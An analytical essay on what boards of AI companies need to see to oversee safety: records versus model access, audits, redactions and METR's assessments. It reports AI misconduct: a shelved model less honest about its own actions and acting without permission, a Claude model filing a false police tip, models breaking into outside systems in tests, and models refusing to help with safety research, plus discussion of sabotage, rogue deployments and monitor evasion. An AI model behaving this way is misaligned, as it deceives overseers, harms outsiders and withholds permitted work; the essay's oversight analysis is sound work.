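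The other case involved speech. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive meeting room. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October. According to the criminal complaint described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), office cameras had recorded the engineer, who had no permission to use the room, near it about six times in September. OpenAI then put a camera inside, which allegedly recorded the engineer checking behind the television. The complaint also alleges that the engineer repeatedly searched for information about meeting rooms and calendars.

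The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November to a single charge of intercepting oral communications, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The complaint gives no purpose for the recordings.

A recorder in that room could have captured strategy, algorithmic secrets or a safety briefing, no matter who planted it. So a company has to protect the meetings and minutes that inform its overseers, even if it never shows them an asset. The risk of a hidden recorder is a weak reason to tell directors less, because executives would hold most of these conversations anyway, and the recorder would pick them up with or without a director there. A director's presence does add one more person who could repeat what was said.

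## Decisions that records alone can support

Since sharing an asset can add to the risk of a leak, it is tempting to give overseers records and nothing else. The argument that this would be enough has four premises:

1. A board chooses among a few options.
2. Records can state the facts that separate those options.
3. Directors could not interpret model weights anyway.
4. Each additional person who holds an asset makes its theft more likely.

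If all of this is true, giving directors the assets would add risk without improving any vote.

### Objections to the premises

When a model is ready, a board can approve it, delay it, limit who may use it or refuse it. With four options, the most it can act on is advice that comes down to one of four words. Let a*(e) be the best option given evidence e, and let the report r state only that option. For this one decision, the report is worth as much as all the evidence behind it:

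Σᵣ P(r) × maxₐ U(a | r) = Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ U(a | e)

This is because the board ends up doing the same thing in every case.

A one-word report leaves the decision to whoever writes it. To pick the word, the writer has to judge how bad a dangerous release would be compared with a delay, and that judgment belongs to the board. The report may also be inadequate if the options change. Suppose that in the release example with three test results, the testers report "release" after a clean result and "hold" after a borderline or failing one. The board's expected payoff is 6.8, the same as if it saw the results. Then the limited release to trusted customers from that example becomes an option. A board that could see the results would choose it after a borderline one, raising the expected payoff to 7.08. A board that sees only "hold" can't tell a borderline result from a failure, so it keeps holding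 and its expected payoff stays at 6.8. In this case, directors need a fuller record than a recommendation, but they don't need the model itself.

Records can plausibly supply many of the relevant facts about a model, such as how often it lied to testers. But a test record covers only what somebody has already thought to test. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until the crisis of November 2023, testified in 2026 that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry". Robertson, Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial live for The Verge, took this to mean that there is no clear-cut way to test for safety. If so, a complete file of test results may still lack the fact the vote depends on, and someone would have to go back to the model to find it. This is the most serious objection to the argument, and its importance varies by decision.

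Directors couldn't interpret the weights, which is a good reason not to send them the file. Whether a competent person should work on the model for them is a separate question. Directors can't check a company's accounts by reading every invoice either, so they appoint auditors to inspect the books and count the stock. Some directors, such as Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano of OpenAI's safety committee, could also propose a test and understand the result, rather than only read a summary.

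People who hold secrets attract attackers. METR's *Updates* list two security incidents in 2026 at METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In the first, attackers stole a digital key that gave access to public models. In the second, attackers probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information.

But the board has to consider how much risk each extra person with access adds. Suppose 50 employees can already copy the weights, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is then about 4.9%, and a 51st person would add about 0.095 percentage points. In the release example, hands-on access justified up to 0.18 points of extra risk, so with these invented numbers the board should give access to one more person but not two.

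### Releasing a model

The records relevant to a release decision include the test results, earlier models' results on the same tests, evidence of how often those tests miss a dangerous model, the safeguards planned for launch and any objections from safety staff. Stokel-Walker notes that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. To use that power well, its members need to know how narrowly the model passed and what worried the testers.

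In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, shortly before its planned October launch. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also worse about pressing on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as quoted by Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

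Anyone who had those two comparisons and knew the threshold could have reached the same decision without access to the model. Testers had to run the model to make the comparisons, so only the people deciding could rely on records alone.

It was also easy to rely on records alone in this case because the results were bad. A company seldom gains by exaggerating its own model's faults, so a director can act on a bad result without much checking. The director needs better reasons to believe a good result, because the company wants to release the model and may have chosen the tests.

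### Pausing work and using a model internally

To decide on a pause, a board needs to know what went wrong, which systems have the same weakness, how long repairs will take and what is lost with each week of waiting. To end the pause, it needs a list of conditions and evidence that staff have met each one. After a 2026 security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and raise its alignment standards. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back some larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and restarted one of them on 28 August.

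A director could follow most of this from an incident report and a list of repairs. The director would find it harder to judge from these documents whether the stronger alignment training had worked, because that depends on how the model now behaves.

A company's staff and its automated agents often use a model long before customers do, so it can cause harm before anyone approves a release. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. The possibility of danger was enough for OpenAI to act, just as a 10% chance of danger was enough for the board in the release example to hold the model back.

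OpenAI later described an alignment test that can block a model from internal use, and monitoring of everything the model does, including its chain of thought. To decide about internal use, a director would want the result of that test, the monitoring alerts and what staff did about them, and a list of the teams using the model and the systems it can reach. A calendar of upcoming releases would help little, because a model used daily inside the company may have no release date, and directors who ask only about launches may not find out that it exists.

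### Security spending and confidence in the chief executive

Directors can decide how much to spend on security almost entirely from records. They need to know how many people can copy the weights, how simulated break-ins went, how long staff took to notice them, which weaknesses remain and what it would cost to fix them. If a theft would cause a loss of 1,000 and a new control would cut the chance of theft from 2% to 1.5%, the control is worth up to 5. Directors don't need the technical details of the weaknesses, which would be useful to a thief.

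A short list of known weaknesses is reassuring only if someone competent has searched for them, so directors should ask who searched and for how long. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

Records are most useful when directors have to decide whether they can rely on the chief executive. The directors can compare what the executive told them with emails, minutes, contracts and declarations of financial interests, and with what other managers say. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the company's independent directors a 52-page memo that included screenshots, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Access to the model weights would not have helped them judge whether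 Sam Altman, the chief executive, was candid. Weights might matter in a dispute about what a model could do, but directors could first compare the executive's account with the test results.

### OpenAI's board in 2022 and 2023

Former OpenAI directors have described in detail what it was like to oversee the company without enough information. Several testified in 2026 in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of "stealing the charity". The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

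OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board in advance. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2024). Toner added under oath that this was no surprise, because the board was used to being poorly informed, and that it suggested Altman was not motivated to help the board do its job. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the entire board had expressed "extreme concern" about the lack of communication, as Robertson and colleagues report. Toner had given the same basic account two years earlier, which matters because a sceptic might discount testimony from Zilis, who was called by Musk's lawyers and has children with Musk.

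Toner said in the podcast that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it practically impossible for directors to know how well those processes worked or what needed to change. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Tasha McCauley, also on the board then, testified that directors did not trust the information they received to let them make informed decisions. One event that alarmed the board was Microsoft's release of a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's internal Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, a former employee who described the incident in court, did not think that model was very dangerous, but she thought the company needed reliable habits before its models became more powerful.

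Toner also said Altman had presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company without telling the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. Lopatto and Field report that Altman testified he had owned the fund temporarily, for tax reasons, and had never received money from it. His testimony answers the suspicion that he profited, but not the complaint that he failed to tell the board.

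Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's new board, and Larry Summers, then a director, rejected this account in The Economist in 2024. They wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" during six months of almost daily contact. They added that ChatGPT began as a research project and used a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That history makes the silence about the launch easier to understand. Their experience with Altman is weaker evidence, because it came after the board had fired and rehired him.

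The board also hired the law firm WilmerHale, which read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. Its review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust and, according to the summary OpenAI published, ruled out concerns about security or the pace of development as the cause. It concluded that the old board had acted within its powers but without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Zilis complained in court that the firm had not told the public what really happened. The new board adopted a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a hotline for anonymous reports from staff, which give directors ways to learn things the chief executive hasn't told them.

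None of the information the directors said they lacked was a sensitive asset. A launch date is commercially sensitive for a few weeks, and an accurate account of the safety processes might help an attacker slightly, but knowing about Altman's role in the fund would not. To spot the problem in India, a director would have needed only the launch date and the date of the safety review, if there was one. The company could have supplied all of this without giving anyone new access to a model.

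The episode therefore partly supports the argument for records. Better records would have helped the directors judge whether they could rely on Altman and whether staff were following the safety rules, but nobody has shown that those records would have been enough to judge whether a particular model was safe.

### Delaware's duty to monitor

Courts have also considered what directors must do to learn about safety. Delaware law governs the boards of both OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic. It requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's main risks, and then to pay attention to the information it produces.

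In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee responsible for food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no process that required managers to report on it. Managers had given the board some favourable information but not the much less favourable reports. The court described food safety as "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

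In 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that managers reported on it only when they chose to, and that employees' safety complaints had no regular route to the directors. The court did not accept Boeing's obligations to the federal aviation regulator as a substitute for monitoring by the board. Both courts were deciding only whether the lawsuits could proceed, so they assumed the allegations were true. The Boeing case later settled for $237.5 million.

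In both rulings, the courts looked for committees, scheduled discussions and reports, much like what OpenAI's former directors said they lacked. They did not require directors to inspect a factory or read flight-control software. But a board can satisfy this duty without knowing enough to vote well, because directors breach it only if they act in bad faith, for example by making no real attempt to monitor a critical risk. Regular safety reports could meet that standard and still contain too little information to support a decision. An AI company's directors may also receive every report on time and still not know whether the tests covered the right danger, whereas Blue Bell's directors could have relied on established tests for listeria.

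### Four types of audit information

Boards can ask internal auditors to check the records they receive. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers how much these auditors would need to see. It uses four types of information from earlier work by Aidan Homewood and others on outside reviews of AI companies' safety frameworks.

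| Type | Examples | What it can establish | What it cannot establish | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | Who is responsible for a risk and what the company intends to do about it | Whether anyone does it | Low |
| Procedural | Internal procedures, system documentation, test methods | Whether a control or test is well designed | Whether it works in practice | Moderate |
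| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | Whether staff follow the procedures | What the model is able to do | Medium to high |
| Technical | Test results, system logs, training procedures, weights | How the model behaves and whether automated controls work | Whether managers and directors respond properly | Highest |

The GPT-4 launch in India shows why auditors need operational records as well as policies and procedures. A policy could show them that the Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review the model, and the board's procedures could show how it carried out reviews. Only operational records would show that Microsoft had launched the model before the board had reviewed it. Gomez and colleagues give the further example of Boeing, where auditors found that staff had not followed the documented procedures.

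The technical category is too broad for deciding what a director may see, because it includes both weights, which are an asset, and test results, which are records. A company that withheld all "technical information" could keep its directors from seeing the kind of results that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Gomez and colleagues argue that auditors cannot give assurance about the model itself without technical information. This is right if the company withholds the whole category, but an auditor denied only the weights can still compare the figures in a board report with the original test results and logs, and say how much the remaining gaps limit the conclusion.

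Procedural information alone can sometimes support a useful judgment about a model's tests, as METR showed with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Before publishing the model's weights in August 2025, OpenAI tested whether a hostile user could make the model dangerously capable by training it further. METR reviewed the methods for these tests and recommended improvements. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR worked from documents, without the weights or any testing of its own. In October, METR published details of its recommendations and what OpenAI did in response.

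Directors can use a review like this to judge how far to trust a test. In the release example, settling a doubt of this kind justified at most 0.038 percentage points of extra theft risk, which might rule out giving someone a copy of the weights but would probably allow a review of documents. METR did not need the gpt-oss weights to assess the design of the tests, though OpenAI had little reason to keep them secret because it was about to release them publicly. However, METR could not have established from the methods alone whether OpenAI had run the tests as described, or whether the model would have failed a test that nobody had planned.

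## Whether the records can be believed

METR could not tell from its review of the gpt-oss methods whether OpenAI had run the tests as described. Directors face this doubt about nearly everything they read, because the people who write a company's records usually work for the company. Records can mislead a board in four ways: they may be false, be true but leave out something that matters, measure something other than the risk the board has to judge, or contain nothing about an event because nobody noticed it.

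### False, incomplete and misdirected records

A record can be false without anyone lying. In February 2026 Anthropic reported on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, meaning that it would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. One experiment suggested that the model was much better than earlier ones at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when told to do so. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic told METR privately that the experiment had flaws and that the model's true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

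Deliberate misreporting would cost a board more. In the release example, the ordinary test was worth 6.1. Suppose the company reports a share f of all failed tests as passes. A board that releases after a reported pass then expects

9 × (0.9 + 0.1f) − 20 × (0.1 + 0.9f) = 6.1 − 17.1f

The test is worth 4.39 if the company misreports one failure in ten, and nothing if it misreports more than about 36% of them. An assessor who could rule out the one-in-ten rate would add 1.71 to the test's value. That gain justifies up to 0.17 percentage points of extra theft risk if a theft is counted as a loss of 1,000 on the same scale. Comparing reported scores with the original test logs should add far less risk than that.

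A record can be accurate in every sentence and still be incomplete. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by a factor of less than two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's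 early-warning threshold, which a director would want to know.

A record can also be true and complete but measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on what Opus 4.6 could do without human help was a small survey of its own employees. METR did not think the survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities. A director could check every answer against the original forms and still not know what the model can do. METR (2026) later examined a related argument, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. A board that mistakes evidence like the survey for a good test may make worse decisions than a board with no evidence, as with the weak test in the release example.

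### Events that nobody noticed

On 18 July 2026 another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up tasks and performed them on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a police tip form. The model filled in the form, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

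The police website marked the tip as spam. The police learned of it only when Anthropic notified them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". On 9 October, Anthropic described the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other actions whose real-world impact it considered minimal.

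The harm was small, but the delay matters to anyone who relies on incident logs. Until somebody at Anthropic spotted the tip, even an honestly kept log would have had no entry for it, and a director who asked whether any model had contacted the police would have been told in good faith that none had.

How reassuring an empty log is depends on how hard someone has looked. If the chance of an incident was p and the company would have detected it with probability d, then

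P(incident | empty log) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If the chance of an incident is 20% before the board reads the log, an empty log lowers it to 11% when the company catches half of all incidents, and to 1.2% when it catches 95%. So a board that receives an empty log should also ask how the company searches for incidents and what share of planted test incidents the search finds.

In another case of this kind, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and found three occasions on which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across by accident in August while assembling material for METR, an outside assessor. There they found a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company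 then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious.

METR reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March, five months before anyone found the January break-in. It agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That remark about public use was still accurate, because the break-in happened in a test. But an assessor in March could not have taken the break-in into account, even if Anthropic had shared everything it knew.

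### What a reader can infer from silence

A reader may be able to work out what a company is withholding. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed this in separate papers in 1981. Suppose a safety test gives a model a grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with each grade equally likely. The company can hide the grade but can't forge it, and the board knows that the company ran the test.

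If companies never disclosed their grades, the board would assume the average, 3, so a company with a 4 or 5 would show its grade. Silence would then mean a grade of 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so a company with a 3 would show its grade too. That would leave 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so a company with a 2 would also disclose. Only a company with a 1 would gain nothing by disclosing, so the board could infer its grade from its silence.

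The argument breaks down if the board doesn't know whether there is anything to disclose, a case that Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company never ran the test. A company with a 1 or 2 can now stay silent, because the board can't distinguish it from a company that has no result. The board's estimate after silence is

(0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.7 ≈ 2.6

The board therefore judges the company with the worst possible model as if its model were middling. A company whose model scores a 3 still discloses its result, so the board sees only the good results.

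Directors can often restore the conditions of the 1981 result. If they approve a list of tests and delivery dates before testing starts, they can see when a result is missing and treat it as bad news. Auditors in other industries already do something similar. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference when an AI company refuses access without adequate justification, as established auditing standards allow. But no list will help with a false tip that nobody at the company knows about, and the result assumes that whatever the company discloses is true.

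### Marked and unmarked redactions

Redaction is the removal of part of a document before a given reader sees it. If the company marks the gap, the reader knows that evidence exists and can ask for it or suspect the worst, but without a mark the reader may never think to ask.

Even a marked redaction rarely proves that the news is bad, because a company may also hide a good result if the details might help a competitor or an attacker. Readers can't tell whether the company's reason is honest without seeing the passage, so it helps to have someone independent read it for them.

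METR has done this for several of Anthropic's risk reports. For the company's first sabotage report, METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted drafts and got further evidence in writing and in conversation. For the Opus 4.6 report, it read five passages missing from the public version, each of which Anthropic had marked with a footnote. METR considered how much the company had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether secrecy was worth the loss to the public, and whether the hidden text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

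Anthropic labelled four of the five redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of these four passages contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety", and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. Overall, the redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

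METR's main complaints were about Anthropic's reasoning. METR rated the information behind all four of the company's central claims as sufficient, but found significant problems with the analysis of three. For example, it doubted that alignment tests were reliable when a model might recognise that it was being tested. A director with the public report and a competent adviser could have found many of these problems without reading the five passages.

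Some of the most useful evidence was in neither version of the report. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and some answers led METR to drop or soften its criticisms. In one answer, Anthropic said that an automated scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, and that people had done a basic check of those. The report had never included this fact, so readers could not have learned from a redaction mark that anything was missing. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included such information.

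Anthropic also revised the report while METR was reviewing it. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions, and recommended the first review to readers because it covered the report as METR originally received it. A board could likewise ask for a review of the original version, since a revised one may not show which weaknesses the reviewer had to point out.

Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team also reviewed the sabotage report, and METR received a draft of that review. Directors have a good claim to see both the internal review and the unredacted report. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving boards and executives full audit reports even when the public gets a redacted version. Directors have a duty of confidentiality, so a company that removes a passage to keep it from competitors has no obvious reason to keep it from them, unless the passage contains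 a secret that even directors should not know.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026 METR tried to produce assurance about Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Assurance is a conclusion about a claim, backed by evidence, from someone other than the person who made the claim. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside the companies between 16 February and 16 March could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

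Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved what non-public information METR could disclose. In May METR published *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an industry-wide report that the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response to their comments.

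METR tested what the models could do by running its own benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, but it relied on the companies' statements for other facts. For example, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists among its evidence the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible. METR had also used this kind of evidence in 2025, when OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). Such answers still come from the company, but they are more useful than a general report because the assessor chose the questions.

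METR's published report opens by telling readers that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. This assurance is more useful than blacked-out text alone, because someone who saw the missing text has judged its importance. But METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant, which it called a subjective judgment. The companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and readers can't tell where.

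Any company could also withdraw without the public finding out, if it did so before approving the release of its information. Readers know which four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth joined and left after seeing an unflattering draft. By Dye's argument, a company with bad results loses little by leaving under such terms. METR had a practical reason to offer these terms, since some companies might never have joined the pilot without them.

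METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability" and that it depends on good working relationships with companies. Those relationships affected the terms it offered and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for this work. The pressure it described therefore came from its need for access, which a rule against fees doesn't remove.

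### The assessment of August to October 2026

METR's next exercise examined one company, Anthropic, in more depth. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic called METR's access "employee-like". It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, so it would let evaluators see the information and publish "reasoned conclusions".

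In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but it reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The agreement allowed METR to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

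A reader of this assessment therefore knows much more about what is missing than a reader of the May report, even though Anthropic hid more of the important evidence. The reader can see that the conclusion rests heavily on METR's judgment and decide how far to trust it.

A British parliamentary committee wanted more than METR's judgment, and its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions. Pip White, who runs the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report or the missing information, saying it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White (2026) accepted in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The first reason concerns commercial harm and the second a possible harm to the public, so the committee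 could reasonably ask how much of the missing evidence falls under each.

METR worked under quite different terms when it reviewed another part of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during its checks. But a company with a veto can prevent a damaging review from being published. A board that commissions reviews should therefore keep a list of them, including any that the company never published.

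### Limited and reasonable assurance

Financial auditors give two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor states it positively, for example that the annual accounts give a fair picture. Limited assurance takes less work, and the auditor states it negatively, for example that nothing they saw suggested the accounts were wrong. A director who reads "we found no evidence of danger" should ask how much work the assessor did, because the statement could be true even if the assessor barely looked.

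Brundage and colleagues adapt this idea to AI companies by defining four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The cost figures below are their estimates and are very uncertain.

| Level | What auditors can reach | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | The model's inputs and outputs, plus company documents and statements, over a few weeks | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
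| AAL-2, moderate | More non-public information, including the company's safety arguments, and direct evidence that auditors gather over months | Sophisticated fraud; secret training runs; problems in areas they did not sample | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Any system or decision, including models' internals, training data, relevant staff and internal messages about safety, with continuous monitoring | Collusion among several parties; tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
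| AAL-4, very high | The above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that the designers of the checks had never thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the highest level anyone had achieved, AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. By these descriptions, METR's autumn work at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2, since its staff spent eleven weeks with internal data and interviews, though it covered only the speed of research.

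The right level of audit depends on which failure a board fears. An AAL-2 audit can catch carelessness and selective reporting of good results, but its auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Directors who suspected their chief executive of misleading them, as OpenAI's did in 2023, therefore couldn't use one to settle the matter.

Higher levels also protect much better against deception than against ignorance. Auditors with complete access could confirm that a company ran every test and reported every score honestly, even if none of the tests measured the danger that mattered. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an AAL-3 audit could miss unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment methods. The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues more broadly, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there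 are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Nor do companies make standardised claims about this risk that an auditor could check. If Cotra is right, an assessor's private verdict is a poor substitute for published evidence, because other researchers need the evidence to find out whether the methods work.

This is a good argument for publishing more, but a board voting next week can't wait for researchers to settle the methods. The board can ask the assessor to say which findings they verified and which are their own judgment, and it can then give the judgments less weight.

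### How much somebody has to see

A board can rely on a record without seeing the asset behind it only if someone the board trusts has seen enough to vouch for the record. How much that person must see depends on the claim. An internal auditor needs the deployment log to confirm a release date. To confirm a test score, an assessor needs the original results or a chance to rerun the test. To support a claim that there were no incidents, someone has to search the raw transcripts, as Anthropic eventually did, and say how much the search could have missed. None of these checks requires giving anyone a copy of the weights.

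The board also needs reason to trust that the assessor is competent and free to report bad news. METR's account of its pilot suggests that even an unpaid assessor may hold back if they need the company's goodwill. Unlike an outside organisation, a board can reduce this pressure by choosing the assessor, ordering managers to grant access and receiving the unredacted findings directly. If managers can end the assessment whenever they dislike where it is heading, the directors should be told that it ended and why.

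## Risk judgments that require using the model

Assessors cannot judge some risks from existing records, because nobody has yet put the model in the situation that worries the board. To judge these risks, someone has to run the model, probe its internals or train it further.

### Questions that existing records can't answer

The company's tests may show how a model answers ordinary users with its safeguards on, but the board is worried about an attacker who bypasses the safeguards or trains the model to drop them. To find out how much the model would help such an attacker, testers have to attack it themselves.

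It is also hard to tell from past behaviour whether a model has an objective that its developers did not intend. Such a model may have behaved well in every test, either because good behaviour served its objective or because no test gave it an opportunity to misbehave. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers testing for unintended objectives much harder than testing abilities, because testers have to establish what a model will do when it gets the chance, as well as what it can do.

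Tests can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose testers give a model 2,100 randomly chosen tasks and it sabotages none of them. Its true rate of sabotage could still be as high as about 0.14%, because a model with that rate has a 5% chance of completing 2,100 tasks without sabotaging any. At that rate, a model given a million tasks a day would sabotage about 1,400 of them. Halving that limit takes twice as many tests. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the model's real work. If the model sabotages only one company's code and no test uses that code, even millions of tests won't detect the sabotage.

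Overseers therefore need someone to use the model only for these risks. Testers cannot run every possible test in advance, so somebody must be able to run a new one after a question comes up. Directors don't have to run the tests themselves, and overseers can judge security budgets, launch dates and the chief executive's candour without anyone using the model.

Work of this kind can also reveal behavior nobody was looking for. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but the pre-release Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with the safety work. A company planning to use either model for such research would want to know this.

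### How much access a tester needs

Using a model can mean anything from typing questions to retraining it. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that such testing misses too much. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter, which has proved unreliable for finding hidden triggers and inputs that defeat a model's safeguards. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

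Black-box testers can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks a dangerous request, they see only the refusal and can't tell whether the model itself would have answered. This matters to a board worried about theft, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter.

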